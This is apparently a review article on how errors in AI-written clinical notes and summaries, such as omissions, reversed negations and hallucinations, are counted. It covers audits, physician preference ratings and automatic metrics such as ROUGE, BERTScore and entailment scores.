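*Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that worked from video of simulated medication histories. In one history, it recorded an allergy to prawns as "nil known". Of its 46 errors, 10 were omissions and 36 were wrong content, whereas omissions are usually more common. The video probably reduced omissions by showing the medicines. The task probably helped too, because the researchers scored specific items such as a drug's name, strength and dose, which left less choice about what to include.

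### A scribe with real patients

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 31 volunteer physicians at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, they used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes on real visits and rated 356 of their own drafts. They noted omissions in 18 percent of the rated drafts and hallucinations in 11.5 percent. In 9.3 percent, the scribe had included something from the visit but got it wrong or attributed it to the wrong person. Some drafts had more than one of these problems.

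The survey had no category for reversals, which could have gone under either of the last two headings. One draft contained an instruction to increase a dose if symptoms improved, contrary to the physician's plan. Another left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and a third left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

The physicians rated the risk from each error on a scale from 0 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 to nine of the 41 hallucinations and seven of the 64 omissions. A hallucination was about twice as likely as an omission to be serious, which agrees with the Tortus audit. Nineteen drafts (5.3 percent) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5.

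The physicians had no recording to check against and reviewed their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A quarter of the reviews came after 21 hours or more. Biro and colleagues point out that by then a doctor may still recognize a false statement in the draft but will find it harder to recall something missing from it. The 18 percent is therefore probably an undercount. It also depends on each physician's own standard, because physicians were judging whether the draft lacked information they would have included without the AI. The volunteers were early adopters, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the researchers requested.

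Lukac and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, a three-arm randomized trial of two scribes with 48,349 visits in the arms that used one, but it provides no error rate. According to Fox and colleagues, the trial measured physicians' experience and included survey questions about errors, but no one audited the notes. Randomization can show whether a scribe saves time or reduces burnout, but finding errors in the notes still requires reading them.

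### Chart summarizers

A chart summarizer works from written notes, so a reviewer can check its summary against the source even for a real patient. Ten physicians at UC San Diego tried the summarizer built into Epic Systems' patient record software, using real records in a test environment. They could add free-text comments. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) sorted the comments on 147 summaries and counted 46 about missing information and five about hallucinations or other false statements.

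*OmitEHR* cites these figures as omissions and hallucinations that clinicians flagged in 147 summaries, but they are counts of comments. Nobody compared every summary with its notes, so the data leave out any error that a physician didn't notice or didn't mention. Some of the 46 omissions may also be facts that one physician wanted and another would have cut. The emergency doctors and primary care doctors in the study needed different facts, but the tool used the same prompt for all of them. The comments are good evidence that missing information bothered users more than false information did, but weak evidence that omissions were nine times as common.

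Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly on how much text the tool could process. It ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and had room for only about 6,000 words, including the summary. One physician complained that it had summarized only two notes. A fact can therefore be missing because the model left it out or because the model never received the note that contained it. A doctor who sees only the summary can't tell which. Newer models can take in far more text, which should help with missing notes but not necessarily with facts the model leaves out.

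One of the five false statements concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. According to the physician's comment, the stenosis was severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. The paper's discussion reports the reverse. A doctor who reads "moderate" instead of "severe" may see less need for treatment.

A tool with more room for text may still not read the whole record. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint in August 2026 about another Epic tool, IP Insights, in Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool used an average of 5.8 percent of the available notes for each of 706 summaries. Hospital notes repeat one another, so leaving out 94 percent of them does not mean leaving out 94 percent of the facts. Fox and colleagues cite research that puts the duplication between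 successive notes at 54 to 78 percent. But an old operation or a drug reaction may appear in only one note.

The Mount Sinai team also built an AI detector that split 671 of the summaries into single statements and flagged 11.79 percent of the statements, or about seven per summary. The team tested the detector on 295 statements from just five summaries, and it disagreed with physicians on about 3 percent. If all such disagreements were false alarms, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong, so Yesil Science goes too far in calling the flagged statements fabricated. The detector checked only statements that appeared in the summaries, so it could not count omissions. When someone generated the same summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9 percent of the time, so two doctors may get different facts about one patient.

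Doctors at Stanford have tested AI-drafted discharge summaries in routine hospital care. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They reported missing information in 25 percent, factual mistakes in 20 percent and invented content in 2 percent, and saw no potential for harm in 88 percent. They reported mistakes about facts in the record, which would include reversed findings, ten times as often as invented content.

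### Why the rates differ so much

The number of omissions per note varies about a hundredfold between studies.

| Study | Visits | Who looked for errors, and how | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Simulated | Two raters with a checklist | About 20 |
| Anderson and colleagues | Simulated | Researchers with a checklist | 12 to 13 |
| Biro and colleagues | Scripts from real visits | Residents who had just read the doctor's part | 2.0 |
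| Fox and colleagues | Simulated | AI models with the transcript, told to refute | 0.25 |
| Taylor and colleagues | Real | Treating physicians, from memory | At least 0.18 |

The products differ much less than the error counts do. Audits that use checklists produce the highest counts. The checklist for an average simulated visit had about 60 items, and each missing item counted as an error, however minor. The residents in Biro's study had no checklist and reported only the errors they noticed. Taylor's survey counted a draft with five omissions the same as a draft with one, which lowers its figure further.

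The reviewer's threshold can change an audit's result. For the second review of 1,295 candidates described above, Fox and colleagues kept the model and the evidence the same and changed only the instruction. Opus 5 upheld 9.3 percent of the candidate errors when told to refute each one if it reasonably could, and 79 percent when told to keep whatever a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 28 to 97 percent. The choice of model also mattered, as GPT-5.5 found errors in 55 percent of the notes when given the instruction to refute.

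Strict review rejects a larger share of omissions than of fabrications, because a reviewer can nearly always argue that a missing fact was unimportant. In the census, 24.6 percent of suspected fabrications survived the attempt at refutation, compared with 6.1 percent of suspected omissions. This helps explain why omissions make up 23 percent of the census's findings but 54 to 86 percent of the errors in the three earlier studies. The census also didn't count a fact as omitted if it appeared elsewhere in the note, which lowered the count further. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected ten for this reason. A team that requires an allergy to be in the allergy section would have counted some of those.

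The number of hallucinations counted also depends on the definition. Fox and colleagues report that researchers at one vendor flagged 35.2 percent of notes at first, but only 9.1 percent once they treated reasonable clinical inferences as supported. The diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy in the heart-attack calls would be an error under the first rule but acceptable under the second.

Bergman and colleagues (2026) measured how the reviewer affects the errors found in a study of 385 simulated consultations from five countries. All the authors work for the vendor whose scribe they tested. Fox and colleagues report that an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the AI notes, while clinicians without its help found them in 6.2 percent of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed three quarters of the faulty notes, or the automated reviewer may have been too strict. A second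 paper by Bergman's group suggests that clinicians can't easily determine which explanation is right. When ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24.

Language models used as judges detect omissions far less well than added or altered content, so they cannot replace a list of what belongs in the note. For now, the fairest comparisons are between products that the same people reviewed in the same way. Biro's two scribes met that condition and still differed by 29 percentage points in their share of omissions, so some of the variation comes from the products.

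The census found at least one omission in 15.4 percent of its notes, close to the 18 percent in Taylor's pilot, but this agreement does not make 15 to 18 percent a reliable estimate. The census applied a very strict standard with the transcript at hand, while Taylor's physicians applied their own standards without a transcript. Both methods probably undercount omissions, for different reasons.

### Evidence of actual harm

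There is little published evidence of patients harmed by an omitted or reversed fact in an AI-written note, largely because few researchers look for it. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 52 studies of scribes in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The review found almost no structured tracking of errors or harm in routine use. A University of Edinburgh review in September 2026 found only 27 articles on how health services introduce scribes, 13 of them empirical, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that the evidence on risks was thin.

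The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety. Harm from an omission would also be hard to trace. If the woman in the invented visit reacted to the amoxicillin, the record would not show that she had mentioned her allergy. Only a recording or her own account would reveal the cause.

Regulators have so far concentrated on who is responsible for checking the summaries. Fox and colleagues summarize the regulators' rules and guidance, not findings of harm. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation is not a medical device, provided that a clinician reviews the summary. Australia regulates a scribe as a device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician did not state. In the autumn of 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration was still seeking comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices.

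NHS England requires health organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit their own notes. But no regulator has set a standard way to measure that rate. For the notes that Fox and colleagues reviewed twice, a supplier could truthfully report an error in either 28 percent or 97 percent.

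## Studies that compare AI and physician summaries by rating or preference

Audits count errors, and the counts depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. Many researchers instead give doctors the easier task of rating a summary overall or choosing the better of two. Doctors preferred the AI summaries in some of these studies, preferred the physicians' summaries in others, and rated the two about equally in several. These studies are less informative about flipped negations and omissions, because a doctor can rate or compare summaries without finding any.

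### What a preference judgment asks

In a preference study, a rater reads two summaries of the same source and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and developers use it to rank models. They also use the choices for training, typically to build a reward model, a program that learns to score the texts people chose above the ones they rejected. They then adjust the language model so that its texts score higher. The label for each comparison records only which text won, even if the rater rejected the other one because of a flipped negation.

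A wrong word is also only one influence on a rating, alongside qualities that raters can judge from the text alone, such as how smoothly the summary reads, whether events come in a sensible order and whether the length is right. A summary that wrongly says "has stopped methotrexate" reads just as well as an accurate one.

Suppose raters compare a well-written summary that contains a flipped negation with a faithful but clumsier one. They always reject the well-written summary if they notice the flip, and choose it 65 percent of the time if they don't. If they notice 20 percent of flips, the well-written summary still wins 52 percent of comparisons (0.8 × 0.65). It wins less than half only if they notice more than about 23 percent.

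In a common type of reward model, the probability that text A beats text B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the texts' scores. A win rate of 52 percent corresponds to a lead of 0.08 for the summary with the flipped negation, so training on these choices would slightly favor the reversed fact. These numbers are only illustrative. A rater might notice the flip, think it minor and choose the summary anyway, which would raise its win rate further. For an omission, q is probably lower, because there is no wrong word to notice.

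Real flips are also rare, which makes win rates even less sensitive to them. The audit of emergency summaries found two or three flips per 100 summaries. If three in 100 of a model's summaries contained a flip, the model would win 65 percent of comparisons with raters who missed every flip and 63 percent with raters who noticed them all. A study of 100 pairs could not detect that difference because its margin of error is about nine percentage points.

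### Overall ratings don't track omissions

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 attending physicians in San Francisco compared GPT-4 Turbo's narratives of 100 hospital stays with those written by physicians, without knowing which was which. They had no significant preference and rated overall quality similarly, at 3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the physicians. Yet the model's narratives averaged more errors (2.91 versus 1.82) and more omissions (1.75 versus 0.86).

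The raters also scored each narrative's potential for harm from 0 to 7. The model averaged 0.84 and the physicians 0.36, both below 1, the score for emotional distress or inconvenience. Individual errors had similar average scores (1.35 for the model and 1.34 for the physicians), so the model's narratives probably scored higher because they contained more errors. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by physicians, had the potential to cause permanent harm or worse, and ten of these were omissions.

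The scores for separate qualities may explain why the model tied despite making twice as many omissions. Raters found its narratives less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13) but more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and more coherent (4.16 against 4.01). Leaving out a fact makes a text shorter, so an omission that lowers a summary's score for comprehensiveness may raise its score for concision.

The simulated primary care study, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, found the opposite pattern. Seven general practitioners wrote 70 patient records, and GPT-4 and a clinician each summarized every record in about 100 words. Raters thought GPT-4 was less likely to leave out important information, but they gave its summaries a lower overall score, 7.00 out of 10 against 7.39. Padding is a likely reason for the lower score. Raters agreed that a summary contained nothing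 superfluous in 91.9 percent of ratings for clinician summaries and only 40.5 percent for GPT-4 summaries. However, they were more willing to accept GPT-4's summaries for clinical use without edits.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had ten residents edit hospital course summaries from 100 admissions at New York University's hospitals. Each admission had one summary written by a physician and one generated by a tool built into Epic's record software. The residents had three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text.

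Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions. They judged the AI-based versions more complete but found that they contained more confabulations, the study's term for hallucinations and other errors. When rating confabulations, they favored the physician-based version in 26 percent of evaluations and the AI-based one in 9.5 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. Most differences were slight, and the combined quality scores did not differ significantly. Small and colleagues did not assess whether the confabulations could cause harm.

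Less editing does not necessarily mean fewer errors. Small and colleagues measured editing by counting changed characters. Restoring the "not" in "has not stopped methotrexate" adds four characters, including the space, or about 0.2 percent of a typical AI draft in the study. Rewriting one clumsy sentence would change many more. The residents may also have edited less because they missed errors. Small and colleagues suggest that AI drafts may lead hurried doctors to make more documentation errors than they do now.

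In one of these three studies, the AI summaries had more omissions than the physician summaries but did as well overall. In another, they had fewer omissions but did worse overall. In the third, they were more complete but less accurate, and did as well overall. An overall score therefore can't replace an omission rate.

### What the raters could check

The largest study produced the most favorable result for AI. Researchers at Imperial College London collected summaries of 1,294 hospital stays, half written by GPT-4o-mini and half by clinicians. Twelve doctors who routinely write discharge summaries assessed them without knowing which ones were AI-written. They approved 92 percent of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70 percent of the clinicians'. They also rated the AI summaries as more accurate, more complete, and less likely to contain potentially harmful mistakes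 or omissions.

With about 650 summaries in each group, a difference of 22 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the doctors saw only one version for each stay, so the result depends on the two groups of patients being similar. Imperial College London's account of the study also does not specify whether the doctors had the patient's record, and it mentions no check for omissions other than a completeness rating. Without the record, a doctor can see that a summary lacks a follow-up plan, but not that it omits a penicillin allergy.

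"Approved with only minor changes" is also a loose standard. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study by the same Imperial group, which gave doctors the clinical notes and asked whether they would sign their name to GPT-4's summary. In the first round, doctors could answer only yes or no, and 53 percent of answers were yes. For the second round, the team revised the prompt, removed less useful notes from the input and added the answer "yes, with minor changes". Refusals fell from 47 to 18 percent, but plain yes answers rose only from 53 to 54 percent. The added answer may therefore explain much of the apparent improvement.

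Restoring a missing "not" is a minor edit, even if the error could have seriously harmed the patient. The 92 percent could therefore include summaries with dangerous reversals that a doctor noticed and considered easy to fix. In the final test by Carenzo and colleagues, doctors would have signed eight of nine summaries, five of them only after minor changes. They judged the clinical narrative inaccurate in two of the nine.

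*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at a Dutch hospital in which eight clinicians compared 292 physician-written summaries with versions from Epic's tool, running on GPT-4o. The clinicians did not know which was which and had no patient records to check the summaries against. Both sets of summaries had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The AI summaries scored lower for completeness and higher for concision, with no significant difference in correctness. The researchers had told the clinicians to watch for hallucinations, but they reported none.

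Without the record, a correctness score mostly measures plausibility. The raters agreed closely on the correctness of the AI summaries (0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all have accepted the same plausible error. If one version recorded an allergy and the other ruled it out, a rater could see the conflict but could not tell which version matched the record. The absence of reported hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that the summaries contained none.

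Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without the hospital record. Their study tests whether a summary would satisfy such a reader. But a flipped negation is most dangerous when the next doctor believes it, so a high score from readers without the record is weak evidence that a summary is free of such errors.

Readers can notice some omissions without checking the patient's record. Of the 20 AI summaries that scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness, half lacked the clinical course and nearly half lacked the management plan. Readers expect both parts in every summary. They are less likely to notice that a particular drug reaction or test result is missing, because they have no similar reason to expect it.

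| Study | Access to the record | How raters looked for omissions | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | Yes, for the 14 hospital doctors who counted errors | Listed each omission and rated its potential harm | No significant preference |
| Small and colleagues | Yes, for 10 minutes per patient | Compared the completeness of two edited versions | No significant difference |
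| Imperial College London | Not specified | Rated completeness | AI ahead |
| *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* | Yes, the full simulated record | Agreed or disagreed with a statement about omissions | Clinicians slightly ahead |
| Mehri and colleagues | No | Scored completeness and could add comments | No significant difference |

Only the San Francisco study includes a count of omissions, and that count is probably too low because the reviewers had no list of facts to look for.

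### How style affects the ratings

These studies provide only indirect evidence on whether fluent or confident wording hides errors. A direct test would change a summary's style, keep its facts the same and see whether doctors' accuracy scores change, but none of the studies did this.

In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026), three blinded evaluators compared medical histories of 20 children with orthopedic problems. They scored the human-written histories higher overall than the ChatGPT-4o versions (5.2 against 4.5), although scores for writing style did not differ significantly. The largest differences were in the description of the accident and the consistency of places and times. So good style does not always outweigh content, at least when the content differs enough for raters to notice.

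In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), physicians' notes scored higher than the AI's for readability (4.64 vs. 4.00 out of 5) and correctness (4.90 vs. 4.52). These scores can't show whether the physicians' notes were more accurate or only seemed so because they were better written.

A recognizable AI style can also count against a summary. In the simulated primary care study, blinded raters guessed the author correctly 89.8 percent of the time. In the Dutch study, both raters trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3 percent of the AI's, despite similar correctness scores. Mehri and colleagues suggest that raters may have trusted AI-written text less because they recognized it. But the AI summaries were also less complete, which could be enough to explain the lower trust.

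Doctors can also wrongly blame AI for an error in a summary. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden et al., 2023) describes a blinded reader who noticed an invented urinary tract infection in one of two summaries and attributed it to the model, although a medical expert had written that summary.

### The case for comparing AI with physicians

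The best argument for these studies is that physicians' summaries contain errors too. A hospital that rejects AI summaries because of their errors will keep using its doctors' summaries, so the doctors' error rate is a better baseline than zero. In San Francisco, physicians averaged nearly one omission per narrative. In the simulated primary care study, raters described 12 cases of inaccurate information in the clinicians' summaries and 11 in GPT-4's. At Imperial, 30 percent of clinicians' summaries were not approved, even with minor changes.

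Comparisons also reduce the effect of how strict reviewers are, because the same reviewers check both kinds of summary. If the San Francisco reviewers missed half of the omissions in both groups, the true totals would be twice as high, but the model's summaries would still have about twice as many as the physicians'. This advantage applies to comparisons of error counts, and a preference vote alone would not have shown the difference.

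A physician may know something that nobody wrote in the notes, and reviewers who check summaries against the record alone would count some of this knowledge as error. Reviewers in San Francisco found slightly more hallucinations in the physicians' narratives than in the model's (0.31 against 0.23 per narrative, not a significant difference), and some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true but undocumented facts. Carenzo and colleagues cite research in which 39 percent of the information in discharge summaries came from outside the electronic record, with up to 11 percent from the clinician's memory.

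In practice, the most important comparison is between a physician's own summary and an AI draft that a physician has checked. Small and colleagues came closest to this, but their residents also edited the physicians' versions and had very little time. The San Francisco, Imperial and Dutch studies compared unedited AI text with summaries that doctors had written for real patients, so they tested the model rather than the summary that would reach the next doctor.

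The claim that AI can outperform doctors at summarizing goes back to a 2023 preprint by Van Veen and colleagues, which appeared in a journal in 2024. Ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4, prompted with worked examples, with summaries by medical experts. They preferred GPT-4's in 36 percent of cases and the experts' in 19 percent, and considered them equivalent in 45 percent. Hallucinations appeared in 5 percent of GPT-4's summaries and 12 percent of the experts'.

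The study was important at the time, but its summaries were much easier to check than a summary of a hospital stay. They condensed radiology findings, patients' questions and progress notes into an average of 15 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words). A missing "not" is easier to notice in a one-line summary of a short report than in a page about a week in hospital. The researchers left conversations between doctors and patients out of the physicians' comparison because the transcripts were too long to read comfortably.

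### Splitting one rating into several

An average score can hide the worst summaries. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* (2026), 15 surgeons gave AI summaries a mean correctness score of 3.56, which the researchers considered good enough for drafts that a clinician would check. Yet 35 of the 150 scores were 1 or 2. Most of these low scores were for apparent errors in dates after surgery, and a few were for medication wording and other details of the operation.

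An overall score can also hide a weakness in one important part of the summary. Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, asked ten primary care doctors to rate two discharge reports for each of 120 patients at a Spanish hospital. Reports by GPT-4.1 averaged 8.14 out of 10 and physicians' reports 7.30. Of the 13 parts of the report that were compared separately, GPT-4.1 was significantly better on six and worse on one, allergies. There it tended to use stock phrases that left it unclear whether anyone had checked that the patient had no allergies.

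The allergy result is a problem with a pertinent negative, which the overall score would not have revealed. The raters knew which reports came from AI, and some authors work for the company that helped develop the tool, so the tool's overall advantage is less certain than the scores suggest. The allergy result is more convincing because it goes against the company's interest.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, separate these judgments more systematically. Their instrument, PDSQI-9, replaces one overall rating with nine questions. They cover whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct and well synthesized, whether it cites its sources, and whether it avoids stigmatizing language. A flipped negation should lower the accuracy score and an omission should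 lower the thoroughness score, even if the summary is well organized.

Croxford and colleagues tested the instrument on AI summaries of real patients' notes. They prompted some of the models to make mistakes so that the summaries would vary widely in quality. Seven physicians read both the notes and the summaries and completed 779 evaluations. The junior physicians took a median of about 11 minutes per evaluation.

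The results support scoring accuracy separately. Croxford and colleagues used factor analysis, which groups scores that tend to rise and fall together. Accuracy and thoroughness each formed a separate factor, while organization, brevity and citations formed one together. Usefulness was associated with organization and thoroughness, but not notably with accuracy. Physicians could apparently find a summary useful whether or not its facts were right. However, most summaries scored high on accuracy, which makes any association with it harder to detect.

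Scoring each quality separately doesn't make errors easier to find. Croxford and colleagues report that agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance, was only 0.39 for accuracy and 0.42 for thoroughness, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher for some features visible in the text, such as citations (0.77) and brevity (0.66). It was lowest for comprehensibility (0.15), partly because nearly all the summaries were easy to understand. They also report a reliability of 0.79 for accuracy, but that applies to the average score of several raters, so a hospital with one reviewer per summary should expect much less consistent scores.

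PDSQI-9 also gives only one accuracy score for the whole summary, so a score of 4 out of 5 doesn't show whether the mistake was a wrong date or a reversed allergy statement.

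## Planted-error tests of automatic metrics

A junior physician needs about 11 minutes to score one summary with PDSQI-9, which is too slow for comparing models on thousands of summaries. Developers mostly use automatic metrics instead. These programs score a summary by comparing it with a reference summary or with the source. To test whether a metric responds to a flipped negation or an omission, researchers plant one in a good summary and see how far the score falls. For the simplest metrics, they can work out the change from the formula without running a test.

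### Word overlap

ROUGE, long the usual metric for summaries, counts the words that a summary shares with a reference. In ROUGE-1, precision (P) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the summary. Recall (R) is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the reference. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "CT shows no evidence of pulmonary embolism", which has seven words. A summary that drops the "no" has six words, all of them in the reference, so its precision is 6/6, its recall is 6/7 and its F1 is 0.92. The correct summary "pulmonary embolism was excluded on CT" shares only three of its six words with the reference, so its precision is 3/6, its recall is 3/7 and its F1 is 0.46, half the score of the false summary.

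Other versions of ROUGE have the same problem. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

| Summary sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CT shows evidence of pulmonary embolism" (false) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| "Pulmonary embolism was excluded on CT" (true) | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

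In a longer text, the missing word barely lowers the score. If a summary repeats a reference of n words but drops one "no", ROUGE-1 falls by 1/(2n − 1), which is 0.0025 for 200 words. Replacing 20 of the 200 words with harmless synonyms lowers it by 0.10, or 40 times as much. Moving a "no" may not lower the score at all. "Fever but no rash" and "rash but no fever" contain the same four words, so ROUGE-1 gives a perfect score.

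Omitting a fact lowers a word-overlap score more than dropping a "no" does, but only because it removes more words. Leaving a five-word allergy statement out of a 200-word summary lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.013. Leaving out five words about a late bus lowers the score equally, if the reference mentions the bus. *RadSight* (2026), a paper on AI that interprets radiology images, rejects word-overlap metrics because they give "no evidence of" no special weight and penalize "heart enlargement" where the reference has "cardiomegaly", although the two terms mean the same thing.

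### Embedding similarity

BERTScore handles synonyms better. A language model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context, so that words with similar meanings usually get similar numbers. The metric pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the summary and averages the similarities:

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(rᵢ, sⱼ)

Here m is the number of words in the reference, rᵢ and sⱼ are the embeddings of a reference word and a summary word, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. Precision is the same average over the summary's words, and F1 combines precision and recall as before.

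A missing "no" is still only one term in BERTScore's average. If every other word in a 200-word summary matches perfectly and the best match for "no" has a similarity of 0.6, F1 falls by about 0.001, which is less than the drop in ROUGE-1. In practice, dropping the "no" also changes the embeddings of the words around it, but often too little to lower the score much. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with BERT, the language model BERTScore is named after. BERT filled in the blank in a sentence with the same kind of word whether or not the sentence contained "not".

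### Entailment

An entailment metric checks whether the source logically supports each sentence of the summary. It uses a model that has learned from labeled pairs of sentences to estimate the probability that one follows from the other. A simple version takes the best support that each summary sentence gets from any source sentence, then averages over the summary:

Score = (1/k) Σⱼ maxᵢ P(dᵢ entails sⱼ)

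Here k is the number of sentences in the summary, dᵢ is a source sentence and sⱼ is a summary sentence.

This design is much better suited to detecting flipped negations, because "CT shows evidence of pulmonary embolism" contradicts its source no matter how many words the two share. If the model detects the contradiction, one reversed sentence among 20 lowers the score by 0.05, which is 20 times the loss in ROUGE-1 for a 200-word summary.

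But a sentence can have support in one part of a record and still be wrong. In the emergency summary that reported an interim plan as the final one, the metric would have scored the plan as fully supported because it appeared in the shift-change entry. A correct statement may also get a low score when a pertinent negative in a consultation is split between the doctor's question and the patient's answer, because neither sentence alone entails it.

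### Full support with partial coverage

Entailment metrics start from the statements in the summary, so they can't detect a fact that is missing from it. Two ratios make the difference clear:

Support = supported statements / all statements in the summary

Coverage = key facts stated correctly / all key facts in the source

Suppose a record contains ten key facts, and a summary states eight of them correctly and nothing else. Its support is 8/8, or 100 percent, and its coverage is 8/10, or 80 percent. The support score is the same whether the two missing facts are a penicillin allergy and a stroke alert or two minor details. A summary that stated only one fact, correctly, would also have 100 percent support.

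A model can raise its support score by leaving facts out. If a summary covers all ten facts but reverses one, its support is 90 percent. Deleting the reversed statement raises it to 100 percent. The reader is probably better off without the false statement, but the score doesn't show that a fact is missing.

*A Hybrid Hierarchical 1D-CNN-BiLSTM Framework for Extractive Summarization* (2026) provides a real example, a program that builds summaries by copying sentences from the source. Because of this copying, its support score was a perfect 1.000 on both clinical datasets, but its coverage of findings was only 0.205 for radiology reports and 0.146 for hospital courses. Its negation consistency scores were also low, at 0.679 and 0.201. Copying a whole sentence can't drop a "no" from it, so these scores probably reflect missing negative findings rather than reversed ones. All of these figures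 come from automated checks that no clinical expert validated.

### Gaps in the reference

ROUGE and BERTScore penalize a summary for omitting a fact only if the reference contains that fact. Suppose the clinician who wrote the reference included eight of the ten key facts, and each fact takes the same number of words. A complete summary then has a recall of 8/8 and a precision of 8/10, for an F1 of 0.89, which is lower than the perfect 1 for a summary that omits the same two facts as the reference.

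Such gaps are common. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections that researchers use to test AI-written notes. PriMock57 contains mock British primary care consultations, and ACI-Bench contains American outpatient visits. The 53 usable PriMock57 notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies with their transcripts, and the 45 ACI-Bench notes averaged 7.1. When minor discrepancies are included, missing facts made up just over half of the total in each collection. Under a written rubric, a third of the discrepancies in PriMock57 and a fifth of those in ACI-Bench were critical.

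These figures probably make the clinicians look worse than they were. The audit relied on a single language model applying a strict rule, and PriMock57's notes are terse by design. A short note can serve the next doctor well and still be a poor reference for scoring summaries, because the metric treats anything the note leaves out as unwanted. But brevity can't explain the 196 plain, material errors the audit found, or two per note, in addition to missing facts, unsupported statements and uncertain findings presented as definite.

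Correcting the references is possible but laborious. Fox and colleagues had a model repair the notes for their benchmark. The repairs took an average of 19 edits per note for PriMock57 and 16 for ACI-Bench, and 17 of the 98 notes still failed the strictest check.

### What happens when researchers plant a negation

The early experiments used general text. Anschütz and colleagues tested BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings of translations to score sentences. In their opening example, a version of BLEURT gave 0.67 to a sentence that had been paraphrased and negated, while a perfect paraphrase scores about 1. They also describe a 2022 study in which Koch and colleagues damaged sentences step by step. Scores fell as the researchers removed or reordered words, but stayed fairly high when the only change was a negation.

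They then showed that training can largely fix this. They fine-tuned a small version of BLEURT on a dataset that paired each sentence with a negated version and a harmless paraphrase. On a benchmark of damaged translations, the new metric's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, compared with 0.15 for the standard BLEURT-20, which was about as sensitive to a missing noun (0.14). However, the new metric barely reacted to shuffled words (0.05, compared with 0.46 for BLEURT-20). The gain may also be smaller on clinical notes, because the team's tool for negating sentences works on verbs, as in "did not enjoy", whereas clinicians mostly write "no" and "denies".

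Some newer metrics react too strongly to negation. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) reworded summaries to add negations without changing their meaning. For example, one summary said that a writer had mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that the writer did not realize it wasn't on that day. MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained to score summaries, often gave the reworded versions lower scores. A metric with this fault might penalize a summary for changing "afebrile" to "no fever".

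Ramprasad and Wallace also raised inaccurate summaries' scores on several metrics by adding true but irrelevant sentences, often by as much as correcting the error did. If a metric averages over sentences, a summary with one false sentence in ten scores 0.90, and adding ten true sentences raises the score to 0.95 without correcting the false one. Of the six metrics they tested, a prompted language model was the most robust, although such models have serious trouble with omissions when used as judges.

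A fair test of a metric needs harmless changes as well as harmful ones. In *Beyond Fluency*, Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of change to reports on MRI scans of the lower spine. The harmful changes reversed findings by adding or removing negations, while the harmless ones replaced words with synonyms, added standard headers or repeated sentences. They conclude that standard metrics reflect clinical correctness poorly, because a fluent, well-structured report can score highly despite clinically important errors.

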